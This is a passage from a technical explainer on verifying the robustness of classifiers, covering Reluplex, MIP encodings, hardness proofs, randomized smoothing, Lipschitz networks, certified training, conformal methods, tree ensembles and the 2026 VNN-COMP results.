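All constraints now hold, so (1, 0.99) is a counterexample with a margin of −0.01. The solver found it without first fixing any ReLU as on or off. In the implementation by Katz and colleagues, the solver splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

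Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it goes, and with c = 2.5 this is enough for a proof. If the two ReLU outputs add up to at least 2.5, each must be at least 0.5, because neither can exceed 2. Both ReLUs are therefore on, so their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2 and contradicts the assumption. This argument needs no split because it uses the assumption that the sum reaches 2.5 to restrict the hidden units, whereas the interval and linear bounds above used only the limits on the inputs.

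Mixed-integer programming, or MIP, is the other common encoding. It describes each ReLU with linear inequalities and a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. When δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A MIP solver then looks for the lowest possible margin. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. For a single ReLU, this gives exactly the triangle from before, so the solver's first bound in the example is again −0.5. At the point (1, 0), both δs are 0.75. The solver then branches by setting one δ to 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

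The first bound depends heavily on the limits l and u. If the user does not know them and enters −100 and 100 to be safe, the encoding is still correct, but the first bound in the example drops from −0.5 to −98.5. Modern verifiers therefore calculate tight limits before they call a MIP solver.

MIP solvers also use cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some fractional solutions don't. In the example, ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + 1 holds on the whole square. Adding it would raise the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5 without any splitting. Such inequalities are hard to find in a network with thousands of ReLUs.

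MIP is sound and complete if the solver calculates exactly and has enough time. Gowal and colleagues used it to check their trained networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time and a linear relaxation could not prove the image robust either, they counted the image as vulnerable.

### Why exact verification is hard

No known method avoids an exponential number of cases on every network, and there is strong reason to think none exists. For ReLU networks, the question "Is there a counterexample?" is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the question's size. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no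 such algorithm exists.

A well-known hard problem can be written as a network much like the example. In the maximum cut problem, some pairs of points are joined by edges, and the task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and each edge two ReLUs. For an edge between i and j, the sum of the two ReLUs is

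ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If every input is 0 or 1, this equals 1 when i and j are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the total over all edges is the number of edges between the groups. Values between 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher total, because the total is a convex function of each input when the others are fixed. The graph of a convex function never curves downwards, so the total is highest when that input is 0 or 1.

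If the margin is K minus this total, a verifier that proves the margin positive for all inputs proves that no division separates K or more edges, while a counterexample shows that such a division exists. A fast, exact verifier would therefore provide a fast way to solve the maximum cut problem and every other problem in NP.

If three points have an edge between each pair, any division into two groups leaves at least two of the points together, so at most two edges run between the groups. With K = 2.5, the lowest margin is 0.5. For each edge, the two upper lines add up to 1 whatever the inputs are, so the linear bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. These are the same values as in the first example. For any set of points, the triangle relaxation proves only the obvious fact that the number of separated edges is at most the total number of edges.

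Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of Katz and colleagues' earlier proof of NP-completeness. To show that the question belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had pointed out that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they had not ruled out that every counterexample might have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on as the proof that a counterexample exists. Once that list is fixed, all constraints are linear, so a computer can quickly find a counterexample with a manageable number of digits.

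The other half of the proof was a translation of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true-or-false statements, into a network. It needed inputs close to 0 or 1, but the small group of ReLUs meant to enforce this also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced that group with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had therefore reached the right conclusion from a flawed proof.

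Sälzer and Lange proved that verification stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends such hardness results to any fixed input region with nonzero volume, so keeping the region small does not remove the worst case. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to try is also limited.

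With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, but many of them may never occur. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line if there are two inputs, or along a flat surface if there are more. Ten ReLUs therefore divide a square of inputs into at most 56 pieces, each with its own combination, far fewer than 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the number of pieces grows no faster than nʰᵈ, and a verifier can go through all of them in roughly that time. The paper also proves that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

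All these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, which nobody needs to verify in practice. The simplex algorithm also takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but adding a little random noise to the numbers makes even those easy, which helps explain why it works so well in practice. For verification, however, Soltanalian proved that even with random noise added to every weight, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly. The theorem rules out one general reason to expect ordinary trained networks to be easy to verify, though it does not show that they are hard.

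### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table's size was a concern for the certified computers on board, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could cover every input to the networks.

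Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system picks the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height.

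Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. The MIP solver Gurobi answered three, each within about a second, but failed whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Gurobi, because its encoding used a very large constant where tighter limits on each ReLU would have helped.

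They then checked ten properties that the system should have. The table summarizes the conditions for each property. The exact conditions give a range for every relevant input.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
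| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
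| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away (a different network): "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

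The violation in the eighth row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was neither of the two permitted options and differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable behavior that the specification wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may give "clear of conflict" a bad score even for a distant intruder if the previous advice was to turn.

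Reluplex examined far fewer cases than the 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off that 300 ReLUs allow in theory. Most of these are geometrically impossible. Fifty flat surfaces divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces, and each of the six layers of 50 ReLUs can divide every piece again, which allows about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces in all. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits in total to prove the first property for 41 networks. The deepest point of the search had, on average across these networks, 47 of the 300 ReLUs fixed by assumption. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits determined whether each of the others was on or off.

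These networks were more than ten times as large as any that earlier tools had verified without simplifying assumptions. The prototype calculated with rounded numbers, so Katz and colleagues did not claim its proofs were strictly sound. Researchers still build on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. The ACAS Xu networks remain a standard benchmark.

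Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to prove local robustness around five inputs to one of the networks. For one of these inputs, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of its values altered the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks. This kind of proof requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

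## What can be guaranteed when exact verification is too slow?

Reluplex sometimes needed hours to answer a single question about a network with 300 ReLUs, and an image classifier may have hundreds of thousands. Developers can change such a classifier to make a guarantee faster to compute. They can have it return its most common prediction across noisy copies of each input, limit how fast its scores can change as the input changes, or train it to be easier to verify. All three methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Newer tools leave the network unchanged but provide a weaker guarantee.

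### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Another group had proposed the method shortly before, but Cohen and colleagues proved how large a radius such a vote can guarantee.

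The radius here refers to the length ‖δ‖₂ of a perturbation δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much.

Suppose that f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. To find how far that share can fall when the cloud moves to x + δ, we have to assume the worst f consistent with p, since p is all we know about f. This f assigns A to a set of points that has probability p under the old cloud and as little probability as possible under the new one. These are the points with the highest ratio of old to new probability density. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore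 has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and another class beyond it.

Only one dimension now matters. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. A share p of the old cloud lies on the near side, so the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the share for A to

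Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ).

This stays above one half, and g keeps its answer, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same R holds in every direction because the Gaussian cloud is round. No formula based on p alone can give a larger radius, because the worst f changes its answer just beyond R.

For example, suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5. If f assigns A to 90% of the noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of that length could change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 grey levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each.

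Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then draws 100,000 fresh ones and calculates a lower bound on p from the count. (The copies must be fresh for the same reason a test set must be.) They allow a 0.1% chance that the lower bound is too high. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, by the same calculation as for a test without errors. Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the largest radius the program can certify is 1.9, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and whose true radius is infinite. A million copies that all agree would raise the limit only to 2.2.

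Each certificate therefore holds with 99.9% confidence, so up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average. This uncertainty comes only from the noise that the certifying program draws. A correct certificate covers *every* perturbation shorter than R, including the one an attacker would choose.

The guarantee applies to g, so users have to run the vote instead of the original classifier. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Predicting without a radius needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. The program abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force it to abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied.

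The base classifier also has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. They tested the result on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| Radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

The base classifier was a ResNet-50, which scores about 76% when trained and tested without noise. More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides the details that distinguish the classes.

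### Networks with a built-in limit

Averaging over noise prevents the vote from changing abruptly. Designers can also build such a limit into the network itself. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

In other words, a change to the input can grow by at most a factor of L on its way to the output. (Strictly, L is any valid upper limit on this factor.)

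Let F(x) be the list of class scores and M the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount, so a move of length s closes a gap of at most √2·s. The predicted class therefore cannot change while

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L).

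The network calculates M whenever it makes a prediction, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra and involves no chance.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 eliminated it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

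Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but finding a useful value for it is difficult. The simple method is to multiply the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. Twenty layers that each stretch some vector by a factor of two give a product of about a million, even if no input is stretched by a factor of two at every layer. The resulting certificates are too small to be useful.

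Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1. They usually choose orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- Add a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This is simple, but the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the limit is not strict.
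- Calculate W from other parameters by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely.
- Change the training steps themselves so that each one leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The third approach made much larger networks practical. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters, and they report that most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million. They used an approximation to reduce the computation in the training steps. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with a simpler operation that shifts some of the values at each position to the neighbouring position. This leaves the length of the full vector of values unchanged. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at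 radius 1 was up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, and it was still improving with size.

A Lipschitz limit of 1 guarantees only a tiny radius if the top two scores are almost equal, so training must also widen the margin between them. A common loss penalises every training example whose margin is below √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz limit and ε is the radius the developer wants to certify. More data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

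The method does not suit transformers, the design behind language models and many recent image classifiers. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so the output can change ever faster as the input grows, and no single constant bounds that rate for all inputs. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

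The randomized smoothing guarantee also follows from a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class A, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any f. It equals Φ⁻¹(p) at the original input and must fall to zero before A loses its majority, so the input must move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p), the same radius as before.

### Training for the verifier

Certified training keeps an ordinary network design but chooses parameters for which a verifier's bounds are tight. Adversarial training uses the altered images that an attack finds, so it can underestimate the worst case. In certified training, the program calculates a lower bound mᵢ on the margin over each wrong class i, valid for every permitted alteration of the training image. It then minimises

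log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

the usual training loss with the true margins replaced by their lower bounds. This can only overestimate the worst case, so

loss under attack ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss from bounds.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows the effect. With c = 2.5, its margin never fell below 0.5, but interval bounds could prove only that it was at least −1.5. If training shrinks the hidden weights from 1 to 0.6, z₁ and z₂ lie between −1.2 and 1.2, and interval bounds prove a margin of at least 2.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.1 without splitting. The smaller weights also make the scores less sensitive to the input, which is a disadvantage if the task depends on fine distinctions.

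The same thing happens in large networks. Each layer multiplies the half-width of an incoming interval by the absolute values of the weights, so large weights of either sign loosen the bounds. Training therefore pushes the weights toward zero. Cohen and colleagues quote the developers of an early certified training method, who reported that many of their networks' weights had become exactly zero.

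Interval bounds are the loosest of the common methods, yet according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they are at the core of all the best recent certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to optimisation: training works better with interval bounds than with tighter ones, although tighter bounds would in principle allow more expressive networks. Developers now often mix the two kinds of loss,

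(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from bounds),

and use a slower branch-and-bound verifier for the final check. The weight α sets how much ordinary accuracy they give up for provability. Ladner and colleagues report 35.5% certified accuracy for a network of this kind on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value. Gowal and colleagues had reached 32% in 2018.

Certified accuracy may also be low because the verifier fails to certify inputs that are robust. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) took a digit classifier trained with one kind of bound and checked it with two other verifiers. The fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs. The slower one, which is normally tighter, certified only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. Using the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, in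 less than half the time the slow verifier took alone. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs were robust.

### Choosing between the three

| | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded network | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9% | Certain, if the constant is correct | Certain, if the verifier is sound |
| Perturbation covered | Any up to a given length | Usually any up to a given length | Usually any that changes each value by at most ε |
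| Model size | Any, including transformers | Up to 2 billion parameters, without standard attention | Mostly small convolutional networks |
| Cost in use | About 100 runs for a prediction, 100,000 for a certificate | One run for both | One run for a prediction, from two runs to many minutes for a certificate |
| Example result | 49% certified on ImageNet at length 0.5 (2019) | Up to 8% above earlier such networks on ImageNet at length 1 (2026) | 35.5% certified on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (2026) |

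The results in the last row use different images and different measures of distance, so they can't be used to rank the methods. If all d values in an image change by ε, the perturbation has length ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a certificate for length 1 covers an equal change to every value only if that change is less than one grey level. Smoothing and Lipschitz limits are therefore better suited to attacks that concentrate on part of a large picture than to faint changes across the whole picture.

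Smoothing is often the only option for a model that somebody else has trained, because it leaves the model's layers unchanged. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that its many runs are independent, so they can be split across several processors. A Lipschitz-bounded network is the obvious choice for a system that must certify every prediction within a fraction of a second.

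### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

The CIFAR-10 network with 35.5% certified accuracy gets only 57.2% of unaltered images right, while an ordinary network gets about 95%. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of loss is inevitable. Zhang and Sun take one side in the title of a paper that Ren and colleagues cite, *Certified robust accuracy of neural networks are bounded due to Bayes errors*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero if the same input can belong to different classes, as with a blurred picture that might show a cat or a dog.

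Robustness adds to this problem when two images of different classes are no more than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so a classifier that labels both correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within ε of each would have to assign it two classes. This is impossible, so any classifier, however it is trained, must misclassify at least one of the two images or change its answer within ε of it.

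But if the classes are always further apart than 2ε, no loss is necessary in principle. For two classes A and B, take the score

F(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest B − distance from x to the nearest A).

This function has Lipschitz constant 1. It exceeds ε at every example of A and is below −ε at every example of B, so it classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that certain ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any such single-output function as closely as desired. So the Lipschitz limit alone does not make a network inaccurate.

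The disagreement is therefore about how close real classes are to each other and whether training can find a good robust classifier from a limited number of examples. The improvement with more data suggests that a shortage of examples causes at least part of today's loss. The need for a proof probably causes another part. The best defended network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the leaderboard gives no certified figure for it, so the comparison with certified networks is not conclusive. Brau and colleagues cite a forecast that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10, however much computing power developers use. If that is right, some loss will remain, but much less than certified networks have now.

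### Conformal guarantees

Some verification tools now offer a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for their exact methods. It relies on conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns a sample of past errors into a limit on future ones. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a version that works as follows:

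1. Choose a probability distribution over the permitted inputs, for example one in which all are equally likely.
2. Train a small network to imitate the large one, and use ordinary sound bounds to enclose every output that the small network can produce.
3. Draw m new inputs from the distribution and measure how far the two networks' outputs differ on each.
4. Sort these m differences and take one near the top of the list as the limit.
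5. Enlarge the enclosure from step 2 by this limit and check whether it contains any forbidden output.

If the enclosure contains no outputs that violate the property, the tool reports that the property holds. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to a small version of YOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. Checking each of three properties took about two minutes and 9,230 sampled inputs. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the enclosure contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the chosen distribution.

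Tumlin and colleagues place such methods between exact verification and testing, but judged by the number of samples, they are close to testing. A tester needs only 9,230 random inputs, with at most one failure, to get the same guarantee from the binomial formula for test errors: with 99.9% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.1%. If no failures occur, 6,905 inputs are enough. For a single property, a plain random test can therefore prove anything about the failure rate that the conformal method can. The conformal method's advantage is that it produces a set of outputs, which engineers can check against further properties or pass on to the next stage of an analysis.

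The set also covers all outputs at once, which helps with networks that assign a class to every pixel. If each of 100,000 pixels had a separate smoothing certificate with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as many as 100 certificates could be wrong on average. Smoothing tools can use a higher confidence level for each pixel, but this shrinks the certified radii.

A smoothing certificate covers every input within the radius, unless the noise sampled during certification was unrepresentative. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, covers only inputs drawn at random, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. With c = 1.999, for example, the two-ReLU network fails on a strip that makes up 0.025% of the square. It is right on at least 99.9% of the square, but a gradient attack can find the strip in a few steps.

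Two of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include a conformal mode. NNV3 returns the verdict "UNSAT" (no counterexample exists) for a property that passes in either the exact or the probabilistic mode, so users need to know which mode produced the verdict before they treat it as a proof.

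## Which classifiers can be verified today?

A computer can verify a single decision tree exactly in a fraction of a second. The best neural network verifiers can check most properties of networks with up to a few million parameters, provided the properties involve only small changes to the input. No verifier comes close to handling a large language model.

### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, each usually about one number. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds the predicted class. An invented tree for the earthquake problem might have three leaves:

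1. If the groundwater is deeper than 3 metres, predict "no spreading".
2. Otherwise, if the nearest open edge is more than 100 metres away, predict "no spreading".
3. Otherwise, predict "spreading".

Suppose a site has groundwater at a depth of 2 metres and an open edge 80 metres away. The tree predicts spreading. If the depth could be wrong by 0.5 metres and the distance by 10 metres, the true depth is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres and the true distance is between 70 and 90 metres. The first leaf requires a depth above 3 metres and the second a distance above 100 metres, so all possible values lead to the third leaf, which proves that the prediction is robust. If the distance could be wrong by 30 metres, a site 105 metres from the edge would fall in the second leaf and be a counterexample.

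This check is sound and complete. Each leaf covers a box-shaped set of inputs, and two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every coordinate. The verifier therefore compares only a few numbers per leaf, which is quick even for a tree with a million leaves.

### Ensembles of trees

Single trees are often less accurate than large collections of them. A random forest takes a vote among its trees, while a boosted ensemble adds up the scores stored in the leaves that the input reaches. For both, the verifier has to find the worst combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰, or 2³⁰⁰, combinations, the same as the number of on-off combinations of 300 ReLUs.

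A quick method takes the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately and adds the scores. It has the same weakness as interval bounds. Suppose a positive total means "spreading" and the distance to the edge is between 50 and 110 metres. One tree gives +3 up to 95 metres and −1 beyond. The other gives −1 up to 75 metres and +3 beyond. The two worst leaves add up to −2, so the method cannot prove that the prediction is always "spreading". But no distance is both below 75 and above 95 metres, so the two leaves are never reached together and the total is never less than +2.

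Exact verification of a forest is NP-hard because the verifier has to track which leaves of different trees a single input can reach. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies m clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1 that counts as true above one half. A small tree can check one clause with three questions and vote "yes" if the clause holds. Adding m − 1 trees that always vote "no" gives a forest of 2m − 1 trees, in which "yes" wins only if all m clauses hold at once. Proving that the forest never predicts "yes" therefore proves that the clauses can't all be satisfied, so a fast exact verifier for forests would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

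Exact solvers can still verify tree ensembles of moderate size. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds across several training methods and datasets. The time depended largely on the dataset and grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the fastest models to verify were also less robust. The methods also differed in the number and depth of their trees, so the experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from boosting itself.

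Kumar's earthquake classifier was an easy case, with 100 trees and only four inputs, and the solver found a counterexample within a second. Researchers also verify other properties of tree ensembles, such as fairness and sensitivity to changes in the input, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) cites earlier verifiers for both.

### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

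A linear support vector machine computes a score w·x + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If every input value can change by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, and some permitted change reaches this limit. The prediction is therefore robust exactly when

|w·x + b| > ε Σ|wᵢ|.

Many support vector machines instead use a kernel, a formula that measures how similar the input is to each stored training example. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities, each a curved function of the input. A verifier can bound each function separately, but as with trees, the functions may not all reach their worst values at the same input.

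A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the class of the closest training example. The inputs closer to example b than to example a lie on one side of a flat boundary, so being closer to b is a linear condition. For each training example b of another class, a verifier can therefore calculate the smallest change that brings the input closer to b than to every example of the current class. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. The size of the smallest change across all such b is the exact radius within which the prediction stays the same. If several neighbours vote, the verifier has to consider many more possible sets of neighbours.

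### The 2026 verification competition

For neural networks, much of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks only seven.

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and most teams in 2026 chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The time limits in a benchmark should total no more than six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances can allow less than two minutes for each on average.

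Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and the regular track includes those that get votes from at least half of the participants. In 2026 the track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Many of the networks are not classifiers. Some steer vehicles, estimate how long an aircraft part will last, or predict how electricity should flow through a power grid.

α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. It nearly matched a verifier that rests on a series of research papers going back to 2018, although it could draw on the methods those papers had published.

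The organisers also entered a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The more elaborate methods are therefore needed mainly for proofs.

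The next table shows eight of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proofs, counterexamples | SuperSimple: proofs, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418, 662 | 161, 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139, 47 | 54, 38 |
| Malware detection | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121, 29 | 120, 29 |
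| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127, 33 | 0, 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139, 38 | 0, 35 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0, 36 | 0, 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18, 0 | 0, 0 |

Progress since 2017 is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex took 110 hours on the first property alone and left four networks undecided. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, though on much newer hardware.

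### Why 94% is too flattering

The sentence filters have only about 4,000 parameters and account for almost a third of all instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those instances. Of the 209 instances it did not settle, 199 came from six benchmarks of image classifiers. It settled 78% of the 885 instances in those six benchmarks, compared with 99.6% in all the others.

Several designers also simplified their networks so that verifiers could handle them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers. For the object detector YOLO, the designers replaced the main part with a much smaller network. Other benchmarks allow only tiny changes to the input. In one about indoor robots, the limit on camera movement is as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees for rotation. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of that benchmark's 100 instances.

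Many of the largest networks have very few inputs. One benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters with two inputs, and another has image generators of up to 68 million parameters with five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input space instead of the ReLUs.

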